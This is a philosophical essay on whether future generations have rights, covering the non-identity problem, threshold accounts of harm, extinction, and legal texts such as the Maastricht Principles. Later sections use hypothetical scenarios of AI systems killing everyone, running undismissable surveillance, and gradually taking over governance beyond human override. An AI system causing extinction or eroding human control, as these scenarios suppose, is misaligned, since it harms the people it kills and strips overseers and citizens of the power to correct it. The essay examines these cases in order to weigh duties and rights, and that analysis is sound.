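Feinberg also argues that humanity could go extinct without anyone's rights being violated. He imagines that everyone converts to an ascetic religion and voluntarily stops having children. He would find the end of the species "deplorable, lamentable", but the people who might have complained would never exist. By the same reasoning, a disaster that killed everyone would violate the rights of the people it killed, but not of the generations it prevented. The rights of future people are therefore a much better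 argument against leaving buried poison for later generations than against causing extinction.

### Whether a duty can come before its matching right

The other main reply accepts that future people have no rights now and relies on the rights they will have later. *The Rights of Future People* (Elliot 1989) is an early defence of this approach. According to PhilArchive, Elliot argues that our obligations can rest on rights that future people "have or might come to have", even though those people do not yet exist. *On Future Generations’ Future Rights* (Gosseries 2008) also defends future rights. As Floris (2026) explains in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Gosseries rejects the assumption that an obligation and its matching right must exist at the same time. On this view, the bomber breaks his duty today, and the children's rights are violated in a hundred years,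 when the bomb explodes.

This reply needs a duty that begins before the matching right does. In *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022), Christoph Herrler quotes Bell's argument that duties normally come first in time, because actions come before their effects, even though rights are the reason for the duties. A driver, for example, has to brake before she reaches the pedestrian. The example shows that such delays are ordinary, but the pedestrian is alive when the driver should brake, so it does not prove that a duty can begin before the holder of the right exists.

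Beckerman and Pasek argue that a right needs a holder who exists, and that rights people will have in the future are not enough to oblige us today. If Billy destroys Tommy's toy, Tommy may have a right to compensation, but he no longer has a right to the toy, since nobody can give it to him. Likewise, they argue, future people cannot have a right to oil or clean water that no longer exists when they are born. De George agrees that people have a right only to what is available in their own time, so prehistoric people had no right to electric light and we have no right to see extinct animals.

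Griffith replies that what matters is whether the people who owe the duty can still carry it out. Nobody in 2200 can hand over oil that we have burned, but we can still leave some in the ground. Partridge argues that no one deprived us of dinosaurs, which died out long before there were people, but that our ancestors could have saved the passenger pigeon. Elliot also rejects De George's view.

Even more strangely, De George's rule would let a generation cancel a duty by breaking it completely. If we poisoned half the clean water, our descendants would have a right to the other half, but if we poisoned all of it, they would have no right to any. The rule is just as absurd in the bomb case. Once nobody can defuse the bomb, nobody can satisfy the children's right not to be killed by it, so under the rule they have no such right. A bomber could therefore avoid violating their rights by building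 a bomb that is impossible to defuse.

Griffith's defence of future rights relies on eternalism, the theory that past, present and future things are all equally real, just as distant places are as real as this one. If eternalism is true, future people exist at a later time, so the third premise of the non-existence objection is false. But the case against the bomber need not depend on whether eternalism is true, because someone who thinks that only the present is real can still say that there will be children in the school, that they will have rights, and that the explosion will violate those rights.

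### A bomb that never explodes

Suppose the police find the bomb after ninety years and defuse it. If rights can be violated only when their holders exist, the bomber broke a duty but violated nobody's rights. Floris thinks this is a serious flaw in the view. In his example, people today spend money on trivial comforts when they could use it to fight climate change, and a later generation unexpectedly solves the problem. He argues that they have still wronged the people of the distant future, because whether we wrong someone should not depend on what others do afterwards. His argument has some force, since a sniper who shoots at a woman and misses has wronged her even if she never finds out.

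Floris would give rights now to "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them to the dead, whose wishes we can respect although they no longer exist. But he thinks expected persons have weaker rights than living people, since being an expected person matters only because being an actual person does. When the interests at stake are equally important, living people come first. For example, he would have a government feed people who are malnourished today rather than protect people two thousand years from now against the worst effects of climate change, assuming the two needs were equally serious. He would not let trivial benefits for the living outweigh the same climate damage.

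This ranking doesn't fit the bomb case very well. The children the bomb kills will be actual people when they die, with as much interest in staying alive as any child today, and setting the timer for a hundred years rather than for tomorrow does not seem to make the crime less serious. Elliot and Gosseries can avoid this problem, because on their view the bomb violates the children's ordinary rights. They have to say that a defused bomb endangered future children without violating their rights, but this seems easier to accept.

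### Unknown people with unknown wishes

Macklin also objected that future generations have no identifiable members on whose behalf anyone could claim a right. Feinberg answers that we must not throw bombs at shadowy figures in the distance if we know they are human, even if we don't know who they are or how many there are. Partridge borrows Galen Pletcher's example of a camper who must leave the site clean for whoever uses it next, even if that person has not been born yet. Herstein (2012) gives the general principle that people can hold rights as members of a type, such as "pupil at this school", rather than as particular individuals. These replies work for a bomb that will kill whoever is in the building. A policy that changes who is born raises a separate difficulty, the non-identity problem.

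We also don't know what future people will want. They may not care about Mozart or forests. Herrler deals with this by relying on basic needs that are unlikely to change, such as food, clean water and a safe place to live, though the details will vary, since some people will need heating and others cooling. These needs are enough to rule out poisoning future people's water, but we can't infer from them whether those people would prefer a wilderness or the wealth we could create by building on it. We can therefore confidently ascribe only a few rights to them.

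Another objection is that future people cannot claim their rights. Partridge quotes Bertram Bandman, who wrote that the holder of a "usable right" must be able to make an effective claim. But young children cannot go to court either, and guardians do it for them. Feinberg distinguishes an agent who merely passes on instructions from one who uses his own judgement, as a trustee does. Future people can have only the second kind, but courts sometimes appoint such a lawyer even for a defendant who doesn't want one. Partridge adds that enslaved Americans had a moral right to freedom when the law gave them no way to claim it. Being unable to claim a right may even make protection more urgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power, in which living people can damage the interests of later generations.

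The power to waive a right is harder to replace. Living people can make many risks acceptable by consenting to them, as when a patient agrees to dangerous surgery. People in 2200 might gladly accept a small risk from buried waste in return for the prosperity that cheap energy brought them, but we cannot ask them, and a representative can only guess. Under the will theory, this is a reason to doubt that they have the right at all. Under the interest theory, they keep the right, and whoever buries the waste cannot use their consent as a defence.

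### How much depends on the word "rights"

If these replies succeed, the basic interests of people who will exist give us duties today, and we owe those duties to them. Beckerman and Pasek would accept that we have duties but deny that future people have a claim to them. Partridge explains why this might matter by comparing debts with donations. We have to pay our creditors before we give to charity, even if the creditor is Exxon and the charity helps the poorest people in the world. Leaving future people drinkable water is like paying a debt only if they have rights. In that case, it takes priority in the same way, and they could reasonably be indignant if we failed to do it.

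Rights could also limit how far a government may discount the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the deaths of thirty children in a hundred years count for about as much as one and a half deaths today. FitzPatrick, in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, argues that discounting future costs cannot weaken the force of future people's rights.

The word "rights" adds little in the bomb example, because a strict duty not to plant bombs in schools would forbid the act just as firmly. Even Partridge accepts that "duty" may sometimes be the more natural word. He imagines that the Phoenicians permanently destroyed the cedar forests of Lebanon, and admits that it sounds strange to say that people living there today once had a right to the trees.

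The word "rights" matters more when protecting future people would require living people to give up something important. Even then, Partridge accepts that other rights can override those of future people.

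## Who is wronged when policy decides who will exist

Claims on behalf of future people are harder to defend when the policy that hurts them is also the reason they exist. If someone hides a bomb under a school, we naturally picture the same children growing up safely without it, because hiding the bomb changes little else. A large public policy changes much more, including who has children with whom. In 2014 the European Commission estimated that Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, might have led to more than a million babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice notes that most of them would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part.

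A policy that changes who is born seems to harm none of the people born because of it. This is called the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit gave the best-known version.

### Parfit's depletion case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a community that can either use up certain natural resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, people will be slightly better off for the next two centuries, but after that the quality of life will be much lower than if the community had conserved them.

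Imagine a woman called Ines who lives in the depleted world 250 years from now. Clean water is scarce and her life is hard, but it is still worth living. She might think her ancestors should have conserved more for her sake.

But conservation would have given Ines's ancestors different jobs in different towns, and some of them would have married other people. Even couples who still met would have conceived at different moments, from a different egg or sperm, and had a different child. One such change anywhere in her family tree would have prevented Ines from existing, and the tree has about a thousand places ten generations back, so a change somewhere is practically certain. The same is true of everyone else alive in her time. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

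Conservation would therefore have led to different, better-off people existing instead of Ines and her contemporaries. She cannot say that depletion left her worse off, because she would otherwise never have existed. People in the first two centuries gained from depletion, so they cannot complain either. On the person-affecting view, an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone, so depletion seems not to have been wrong.

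Parfit thought that such a large fall in the quality of life must give us some reason not to deplete. He concluded that the moral theory we need can't be purely person-affecting. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same number of cases of the same disability. One treats pregnant women, while the other tests women before conception and advises some to wait two months, so that they have different, healthy children. Only the first makes any particular child better off, but Parfit held that it would make no moral difference which one we cancelled.

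This gives us a reason to conserve without giving Ines a right. It also leads to a problem that Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If we simply add up everyone's well-being, a vast population with lives barely worth living can come out better than a smaller one that flourishes. A few philosophers deny that depletion is wrong. David Boonin suggests that we condemn it only because when people have hard lives, someone has usually made them worse off, and we forget that this case is an exception. But Parfit points out the exception to his readers, and most still think depletion is wrong.

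Anyone who wants to defend Ines's rights has to show that depletion wronged her even though it didn't make her worse off.

### The threshold account of harm

One way to do this is to change the definition of harm. The usual definition involves a comparison: Ben harms Anna if he leaves her worse off than she would have been if he had left her alone. On the threshold account, a person is harmed if left below a minimum standard, even if he or she would otherwise not have existed. Lukas Meyer, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice, defends a version with three conditions. An act harms someone only if:

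- it causes her to be below the standard, or to come into existence below it;
- she would not be in that state if the agent had not acted in a way that affected her at all;
- the agent, if some harm was unavoidable, failed to keep it as small as possible.

If the minimum includes enough clean water and Ines lacks it, depletion harmed her. She is worse off than she ought to be, though no worse off than she would otherwise have been.

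Simon Caney treats human rights as minimum standards. On his view, we wrong people if we foreseeably place them below a level that morality requires. This fits how we normally apply such rights. A judge can decide whether a prison cell is inhuman without knowing how the prisoner would have lived if the state had not imprisoned him.

The threshold account misses some obvious harms, such as the theft of a sports car from a rich man who remains far above any sensible minimum. Meyer therefore also considers a combined definition, on which an act can harm someone either by making him worse off or by leaving him below the threshold. This definition covers the theft but not every case of depletion. Suppose we measure well-being from 0 to 100 and set the minimum at 50. If conservation would give people 90 and depletion gives a different set of people 45, everyone in the depleted world has a complaint.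 If depletion gives them 55, nobody does, although well-being is still 35 points lower than under conservation.

Much depends on where we set the minimum. Meyer considers the average level of well-being, but if only equality mattered, any level would be acceptable as long as everyone was equally badly off. He finds basic needs more plausible, because people who cannot meet them suffer serious damage whatever their tastes or culture. Critics object that any line is arbitrary, since a line at 50 would treat someone at 49 very differently from someone at 51. That objection is reasonable for borderline cases, but Ines's lack of water is not a borderline case.

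### Woodward's airline passenger

James Woodward argued that a choice can violate someone's right without leaving that person worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also said that bringing someone into a flawed existence harms that person if it violates a right, though he did not mean harm in the ordinary comparative sense. In his 1986 example, an airline's ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his right not to face racial discrimination. In the same way, if Ines has a right to clean water, depletion could violate it even though she would not exist without it.

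An important difference between the cases is that the ticket agent had no idea the plane would crash, whereas people choosing depletion could know beforehand that conservation would produce other people instead of Ines. Parfit thought that in such a case we might treat the right as waived. When an unconscious patient urgently needs heart surgery, the surgeon cuts open his chest without permission, and we don't accuse her of assault because we assume he would have agreed. Ines would presumably also agree to a life with too little water if the alternative was no life.

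Gregory Kavka's example of the slave child makes this much harder to accept. A couple sign a $50,000 contract with a rich man to conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth as a slave. Without the contract, they would have had a different child or none. The child suffers but has a life worth living, and may well be glad to exist. Hardly anyone would conclude that the child has waived the right not to be a slave.

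Meyer answers that a person can have a legitimate complaint about an act without wishing that it had never happened. The surgeon and the couple also act for different purposes, since the surgeon cuts to help the patient and the couple want the money. Depletion is more like the contract, because people choose it for their own benefit and leave Ines to live with the consequences.

But Woodward's view may be too strict. Suppose a couple are slaves with no hope of escape, so any child they have will be a slave too. If bringing a child into slavery always violates the child's rights, then these parents wrong any child they have, and that conclusion seems unfair to them. One response is that a child has a complaint only against people who exploited it, such as the slaveholder. For governments, this means asking what they could have done. A country that never had enough clean water has not treated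 its future citizens as badly as one that had plenty and used it up.

### Kumar on wronging without harm

Rahul Kumar uses contractualism to argue that we can wrong future people even if we cannot harm them. On this theory, developed by T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People are entitled to expect others to follow those principles, and someone who breaks them can wrong a person whatever the consequences, as a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian he narrowly misses.

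Kumar applies the principles to people as holders of positions, such as parent and child, so we don't have to know who will fill them. Ines could complain as a member of a later generation whose basic interests an earlier one ignored. Whoever lived at that time would have had the same complaint.

This avoids the arithmetic of thresholds, but the complaint may not be Ines's own. She could hardly reject a principle permitting depletion as bad for her, because she would not exist without the depletion. If she rejects it on behalf of anyone who might have been in her position, her objection starts to resemble Parfit's, which was about how well people's lives go, whoever they turn out to be. Kumar can reply that those who chose depletion let down a particular person, and that she is the one entitled to resent it.

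The three replies give Ines different complaints, and none shows that she was entitled to the best life her ancestors could have arranged for somebody. They do make a good case that people wrong her if, for their own convenience, they foreseeably leave her without the basic conditions of a decent life.

### If nobody comes after us

All these replies assume that Ines will exist. If humanity dies out before she is conceived, she has no complaint under any of them, which fits Feinberg's view that extinction does not violate the rights of the people it prevents from existing. The only right of hers that extinction could violate is a right to be brought into existence, and almost nobody accepts such a right. If it existed, every couple who used contraception would be violating the rights of the children they might have had.

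The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) are consistent with this result. They define future generations as those that do not yet exist "but will exist", and they recognise no right of an embryo or fetus to be born. A generation that never exists because of extinction is therefore not a future generation under this definition.

This is awkward for anyone who bases the whole case against extinction on the rights of the unborn. Suppose an engineered virus made everyone alive permanently infertile but did no other damage. It would violate the rights of living people who wanted children, but not the rights of anyone in 2200, because no one would be alive then. A policy that left a billion people in 2200 without clean water could violate the rights of all of them. If we considered only the rights of future people, we would have to worry more about the water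 than the virus.

It is also hard for future people to complain about a risk of extinction, because if the disaster happens, they never exist, and if it does not, they have apparently lost nothing. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catriona McKinnon argues that creating the means of extinction undermines people's security even if extinction never comes. People born in 2060 into a world that a badly controlled AI system could destroy at any time might therefore have a complaint.

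### What else could make extinction wrong

People killed by a disaster have rights, whatever we think about the unborn. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two. Someone who will die can reasonably reject a principle that permits killing her. The first two reasons fail because merely possible people can't reject anything and civilisation is not a person. On this view, the voluntary extinction that Feinberg found deplorable might not be wrong if it caused no suffering.

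Some critics reply that nothing in contractualism rules out claims by possible people. But contractualists who accepted such claims would have to explain why the claims don't oblige couples to have as many happy children as they can.

Others think that Finneron-Burns leaves out much of what is bad about extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young, but that, unlike in extinction, other people will outlive them.

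Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two explanations of why humanity's survival matters. The first, which many longtermists believe, is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The second is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. People who love a forest want it to last, but they need not want as many trees as possible. Similarly, we could have a strong reason to prevent extinction without having to fill the galaxy with people.

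It is not obvious what we would have to sustain for humanity to survive. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns observes that most people don't think humanity is just all the human beings alive at a given time, and that Frick does not say exactly what humanity's survival would involve. This could become a practical question if AI systems took over most of what people now do. If ten billion people lived comfortably but decided nothing, whether humanity had survived might depend on what we mean by "humanity".

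Living people may also need others to come after them. Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our projects would lose their point if we knew nobody would come after us. A scientist looking for a cancer treatment that will take sixty years to develop, for example, is working mostly for people she will never meet. Meyer adds that we may have a duty not to destroy what earlier generations left us, or the conditions that such projects need. He thinks we would owe this duty to past and present people, even though future people would also benefit.

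The disagreement about lost future lives matters less when an AI system kills everyone against their will. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) divides views on extinction into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. On an equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. On a further-loss view, the absence of future people or of humanity is an additional loss. Finneron-Burns's position is close to an equivalence view and Frick's to a further-loss view, but both give us reason to condemn a violent extinction. They would disagree more about how much living people should sacrifice to prevent one.

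### Surveillance that later generations inherit

Future people's rights are much more relevant if AI leaves them alive under bad conditions. For example, a government could install cameras, microphones and AI software in 2035 that together track everyone's movements and conversations. Officials could use the system to find opponents before they organise, so that nobody manages to remove it. A woman born under that system in 2100 would never have had a private conversation.

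The system has changed where people go and whom they dare to meet, so she would not have existed without it. On the usual definition of harm, the officials of 2035 did not harm her. On Caney's view, they did wrong her if the minimum includes the privacy that human rights law already protects. This is less certain if the minimum covers only needs such as food, water and shelter, because a government can keep people under constant watch and still meet those needs.

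Woodward's view avoids that difficulty because it treats privacy as a right whether or not losing it lowers her overall well-being. Parfit's point about waiving rights is also weaker here because, although she may be glad she was born, continued surveillance does nothing to keep her in existence. Every day officials leave the system running, they make her worse off than if they switched it off, and the non-identity problem does not arise for that choice.

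That complaint, however, is against the officials of 2100. If the system's designers have made it impossible to switch off, those officials may have no choice, and the only people who could have prevented the violation lived in 2035. The threshold account or one of its rivals is then needed to connect the people of 2035 with the woman they wronged. The Maastricht Principles make a similar connection by listing the development of surveillance technology among the ways a state can violate future people's rights.

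People already born have a simpler claim. A child who is five in 2035 will be seventy in 2100. She would have existed without the system, so she can say that it made her life worse in the ordinary sense.

### Gradual loss of control over institutions

Suppose instead that no government sets out to oppress anyone. Over fifty years, ministries let AI systems draft budgets, courts let them decide appeals, and companies let them choose directors. Each step saves money. By 2090 nobody understands the systems well enough to overrule them, and elections change only who announces the systems' decisions.

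People in that world might be healthier and richer than we are. If the threshold covers only needs, they have no complaint. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs, and on Woodward's view someone could violate that right while making them rich. A more suitable minimum for this case comes from John Rawls, who held that each generation should save enough for its successors to establish and keep just institutions. A generation that left plenty of money but no institutions that people could control would fail that standard.

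The objection that people can waive their rights is stronger here than in the surveillance case, because people in 2090 might prefer to let the machines govern. But a person who lets someone else manage her money can normally change her mind, and these people can't. Their contentment would be better evidence of consent if they could take back control.

It would also be difficult to say who violated the rights of people in 2090. No single decision in those fifty years took control away from people, and the official who automated one set of appeals may have done nothing wrong. Those rights therefore support a duty to keep such decisions reversible more clearly than they support a complaint against any particular official.

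### Sudden extinction

If an AI system killed everyone in 2036, all of its victims would exist when it killed them. Most are alive today, but at about 130 million births a year, roughly one in seven would be a child born after 2026. Those children do not exist yet, but their right to life counts. The people who would have been born after 2036 would never exist, so they have no rights for the disaster to violate.

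If extinction came later, in 2126 for example, almost everyone it killed would be someone who does not exist yet. The rights at stake would still belong to the people alive at the time, not to the much larger number who might have followed them.

A government's duty to guard against the near-term disasters that worry many AI researchers therefore rests mainly on the right to life of people it already has to protect. Frick's argument and longtermism may give it further reasons to act, but neither depends on future people having rights.

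The outcomes can also conflict. Suppose the only way to stop anyone from building a lethal AI system were to watch everyone permanently. Living people's right to life would support the surveillance, while their privacy and that of later generations would count against it. But in this case those later generations would owe their existence to the surveillance, just as the heart patient owes his life to the surgeon, and Parfit could more plausibly say that they would accept it. A government that wanted to rely on their consent would first have to show that nothing less intrusive would work.

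## What declarations, constitutions and treaties say about future generations

Philosophers disagree about whether a woman born under permanent surveillance in 2100 has a claim against the officials who installed it in 2035. A lawyer acting for her would ask what states have agreed to. Many legal texts mention future generations, but most give future people much less than a right.

The charter of a town beside a lake might open with the founders' hope that their descendants will live well there. It might require the council to consider descendants' interest in a clean lake before licensing a factory, or go further and require the council to keep the lake clean. It might also give descendants a right to a clean lake, which somebody could enforce for them. If the council only has to consider descendants' interest, it can still license a factory that would pollute the lake. A duty to keep the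 lake clean would rule that out, although perhaps nobody would be entitled to sue on the descendants' behalf if the council breached it.

### Preambles, interests and duties

The UN Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". The Charter binds states, but this phrase explains why they founded the UN and imposes no specific duty on them.

UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the responsibilities of present generations towards future ones makes present generations responsible for fully safeguarding the "needs and interests" of present and future generations, according to *Safeguarding human rights for future generations* (Cegonho, 2024). Another article provides that scientific and technological progress should not compromise the preservation of the human species. That would cover an AI system capable of causing extinction, but the declaration is soft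 law.

Some treaties contain binding duties. Countries that join the World Heritage Convention of 1972 must protect their heritage sites and pass them on to future generations. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine forbids medical interventions that aim to change the genes of a patient's descendants. The convention limits a technology partly for the sake of people not yet born, without saying that they have rights.

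*Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 count by Araújo and Koessler, which found that 41% of the world's constitutions explicitly protect future generations. Its examples include Switzerland and Ukraine, whose constitutions mention future generations in the preamble, while Germany's Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life out of responsibility for future generations. The 41% therefore doesn't measure how many constitutions give future people rights, or how many impose a duty that a judge could enforce. *Future proofing EU law* (Sulyok, 2025) finds no explicit obligation to protect future generations in the EU's founding treaties.

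The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations on 22 September 2024. In *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023) had urged states to affirm the value of future people and to concentrate on four subjects, including emerging technology and existential risk. Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley used, co-wrote that paper. The declaration consists largely of principles and commitments, such as a promise to preserve languages and cultural heritage. Like other General Assembly declarations, it is soft law, although Cegonho had predicted that it would contain legally binding obligations. On the same day, states adopted a Global Digital Compact, in which they recognised an urgent need to assess what AI could do to "the well-being and rights of individuals", in a passage that does not mention future generations.

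Cegonho, a Portuguese politician, wrote his report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members are national legislators. In a draft resolution, he lists "rapid technological advances" among the significant risks to future generations' rights, along with inequality, health emergencies and war. He does not name AI or propose any rule for it. The draft only invites governments to promote their "political will" to uphold future generations' rights.

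| What future generations get | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| A mention | Preamble of the UN Charter (1945) | Part of a binding treaty, but creates no specific duty |
| Protection of their interests | UNESCO declaration (1997) | Soft law |
| Political commitments by states | UN Declaration on Future Generations (2024) | Soft law |
| Duties of living people or states | World Heritage Convention (1972); Germany's Basic Law | Binding |
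| Human rights of their own | Maastricht Principles (2023) | Soft law, written by experts |

This pattern has a few national exceptions, such as a 2005 Rwandan environmental law that refers to equal rights for present and future generations. Among international texts, though, the one with the most to offer future people has the least authority.

### The Maastricht Principles

Experts, not states, wrote the Maastricht Principles. Fifty-eight people endorsed them in a personal capacity, including current and former UN rapporteurs and members of the committees that monitor human rights treaties. The drafters describe their work as both clarifying existing law and a "progressive interpretation and development" of it, so it is hard to tell which principles report the law and which propose to change it. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles*, which explains the drafters' thinking, considers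 the principles' most important contribution to be treating future generations as rights-holders, whereas recent UN texts had referred only to their "interests".

Four of the principles matter most for the disputes about AI.

**Discounting.** Principle 6(e) treats valuing future lives less than present ones as discrimination, and specifically includes discounting. A standard cost-benefit analysis, in which a death in 2100 counts for less than a death today, would therefore discriminate against people not yet born. Officials could presumably still allow for uncertainty by counting a one-in-ten chance of a death in 2100 as a tenth of a death.

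The drafters agree with longtermists that future lives matter as much as ours, but they did not adopt the longtermist approach of comparing total benefits across generations. Under Principle 7(c), restrictions that protect future generations must not "impair or nullify" the rights of people alive now. For example, a government could not cut off the welfare benefits a woman needs to live on because the money would help more people in 2200. The drafters also disagree with Floris, who would give future people weaker rights than the living.

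Principle 7(a) requires states to remedy violations among people alive today, both for their own sake and so that the damage does not pass to later generations. The Dutch benefits scandal shows how damage can pass down, since a family that loses its home may have less to give its children and grandchildren. A government therefore can't use the Principles to justify postponing compensation for the parents. But the Principles don't specify how a regulator with ten inspectors should divide them between looking for biased software and examining the most capable models.

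Principle 9(c) puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity once there are reasonable grounds to fear that it will violate future people's rights. The burden grows with the scale of the threat and the difficulty of repairing the damage, so a company developing highly capable AI would have to meet a very demanding standard. Shifting the burden this way goes well beyond existing law, as the pulp mills ruling shows. An awkward consequence is that the rule would also cover a moratorium on AI, since that is state conduct too. If the moratorium might delay medicines that people in 2060 will need, the government would have to justify it.

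Under Principle 29, future people are victims if they face a "substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk" of a violation, even if they do not exist yet and the harm has not happened. If the police defuse the school bomb in time, the children were still victims for as long as the risk to them was substantial and foreseeable, although on Elliot's and Gosseries's view nobody's rights were violated. This matters because Principle 30 would let representatives go to court for future people, and a lawsuit is much more useful before the harm occurs.

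### What the Principles cover on AI

Principle 17(m), which mentions AI by name, makes it a violation of future generations' rights for a state to develop or use AI systems that threaten their "full enjoyment" of human rights. It covers a state's own actions, such as a ministry building a surveillance system. Two other principles are relevant to private developers. Principle 19 covers a state's failure to regulate companies or scientific research when the danger is foreseeable, and Principle 25 gives businesses responsibilities of their own.

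"Threaten the full enjoyment" is a very broad phrase. Basson and colleagues, who include all seven of the Principles' drafters, apply it to both current harms and long-term risks from AI. They warn that algorithms can reinforce discrimination and increase unemployment, and they cite UN advice on hiring software and credit scoring when discussing the neighbouring clause on surveillance. They also write that some forms of AI development "may pose serious threats to human existence", but give no probability and don't explain how this would happen. They don't address the difficulty that the Principles give no rights to people who would never be born because of an extinction.

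Basson and colleagues also discuss the Council of Europe's AI convention, which does not mention future generations' rights. They argue that it "necessarily implies" a duty to consider them, because the convention covers an AI system's whole life and many systems will operate for years. The argument has some merit, since a welfare agency that installs a scoring system in 2027 and keeps it until 2045 can foresee using it on families with children born in 2035. But most of the people affected during those years are already alive, and the example supports a duty to look eighteen years ahead rather than two hundred. "Necessarily" is too strong, because the treaty's negotiators left states so much discretion.

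### Whether treaties without a time limit cover the unborn

Principle 2 bases future generations' rights on human rights law, on other international law that recognises duties towards them, and on general principles found in the laws and customs of many peoples. The main inference from the human rights treaties goes like this:

1. The treaties recognise the rights of all members of the human family.
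2. No human rights treaty limits those rights to people alive now.
3. People born in 2100 will be members of the human family.
4. So the treaties already give them human rights.

The second step relies on the treaties' silence about time limits, which is not enough to support the conclusion. A library rule with no end date might let every member borrow six books. Somebody who joins in 2060 will be able to borrow six books then, but she has no borrowing rights today. Similarly, the treaties may protect people born in 2100 once they are born. There could still be duties today based on the rights they will have later, but something in the treaties would have to create those duties.

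The treaties also define whom a state must protect. Under Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, each state owes its duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the European Convention similarly covers everyone within a state's jurisdiction. People who have not been born, such as someone who will be born in Rotterdam in 2100, are not yet within any state's jurisdiction.

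Defenders of the Principles could answer that she will be in Dutch jurisdiction when the harm reaches her, and that the same Dutch state will still owe duties under the treaty. This is a reasonable reply for a state's own future inhabitants. It is much less convincing if an AI system built in California harms people in Nairobi in 2100. Principle 14 would give a state duties wherever its conduct has foreseeable effects on human rights, but, as Cegonho complains, the European Court of Human Rights has refused to treat an effect abroad as enough for jurisdiction. (The jurisdiction objection has less force against the separate covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which has no such clause.)

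As further evidence, Basson and colleagues quote the drafting record of the Universal Declaration, in which the aim was to defend human rights and "ensure that future generations would enjoy them". The drafters clearly expected human rights to last, but people can write a constitution for the long term without giving any rights today to those not yet born.

The commentary also relies on what states and UN bodies have done since. International law allows judges to interpret a treaty in light of later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning. Several UN committees have mentioned future generations, including the Human Rights Committee in General Comment 36 on the right to life. These committees are influential, but they are not parties to the treaties. States themselves accepted in a 2022 General Assembly resolution that environmental damage threatens the ability of "present and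 future generations to enjoy human rights". But this need not mean that future generations already have rights, because someone's enjoyment of a right can be threatened before she has it. For example, a government that abolishes elections threatens the voting rights of children too young to vote.

Basson and colleagues also cite even weaker evidence, such as a clause in the Arab Charter on Human Rights about preparing "new generations" for a free and responsible life, which seems to be about bringing up young people. They describe the rights of future generations as "emerging" as a general principle of law, which is more cautious than Principle 2's statement that future generations are "legally entitled" to human rights. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because states have accepted many specific duties that benefit future people but have not agreed that future people already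 hold the full range of human rights.

In the University of Auckland's *Due Regard for Future Generations*, law professor Caroline Foster asks whether international law already contains a less demanding, unrecognised requirement of "due regard" for future generations. Under such a requirement, a government could have to examine how a surveillance system would affect people in 2100 before installing it, without having to decide whether those people have rights now. Governments might accept this more easily, but they could satisfy a weak version with a few paragraphs in an impact assessment.

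### Whether "future generations" hides the living

Some lawyers object to any talk of "future generations". In *Against future generations*, published in the European Journal of International Law, Humphreys (2022) examines how the phrase works in debates about climate change, including the ideas of sacrifice and legacy that go with it. He concludes that it "obfuscates" and blurs important boundaries. He worries, among other things, that it hides injustice among the living. For example, if a minister promises to save the climate for "our grandchildren", the phrase groups the heirs of an oil company's owners with the grandchildren of farmers whom drought has already ruined. It also makes the farmers' losses sound like a problem for later. This objection resembles the distraction argument about AI.

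Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023), in *In Defence of Future Generations*, reply that Humphreys describes the discussion too narrowly. They draw on indigenous law and environmental cases to show that people talk about future generations in many other ways. The constitution of the Iroquois, which Hale and colleagues quote, instructs leaders to consider the welfare of the whole people, including those living now and "the unborn of the future". Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues think such ideas could make international law more just if lawyers keep listening to the communities most at risk. Peter Lawrence also wrote a reply, and Humphreys (2023) responded to all four critics in *Taking future generations seriously*.

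Wewerinke-Singh helped to draft the Maastricht Principles, and Principle 7 is a good answer to Humphreys on legal wording because it also requires states to address injustice among the living. But Humphreys is also concerned about the effects of rhetoric, and a well-drafted clause can't stop a minister from talking about grandchildren to avoid discussing today's farmers. Finding out how often that happens would require studying what politicians do after making such speeches.

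Jones (2025) argues in *No Future for Future Generations* that international environmental law imagines only some people as future generations and ignores other species. National law can exclude people more obviously, as when the main American environmental statute refers to the needs of "present and future generations of Americans". Yet Hale and colleagues point out that most people born in the rest of this century will live in the Global South, so a government that took future generations seriously would have to think mainly about people in poorer countries.

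### Children and the unborn

Nolan argues in *Children and Future Generations' Rights before the Courts* that imprecise definitions of future generations, especially in relation to children, have hampered lawyers and judges in environmental cases. Nolan, who also endorsed the Maastricht Principles, warns that if courts use children's rights to deal with problems between generations, those rights may become "future generations rights by other means". An eight-year-old girl has claims of her own, for instance to a school that does not grade her with biased software, and a judge who sees her mainly as a representative of people not yet born might overlook them.

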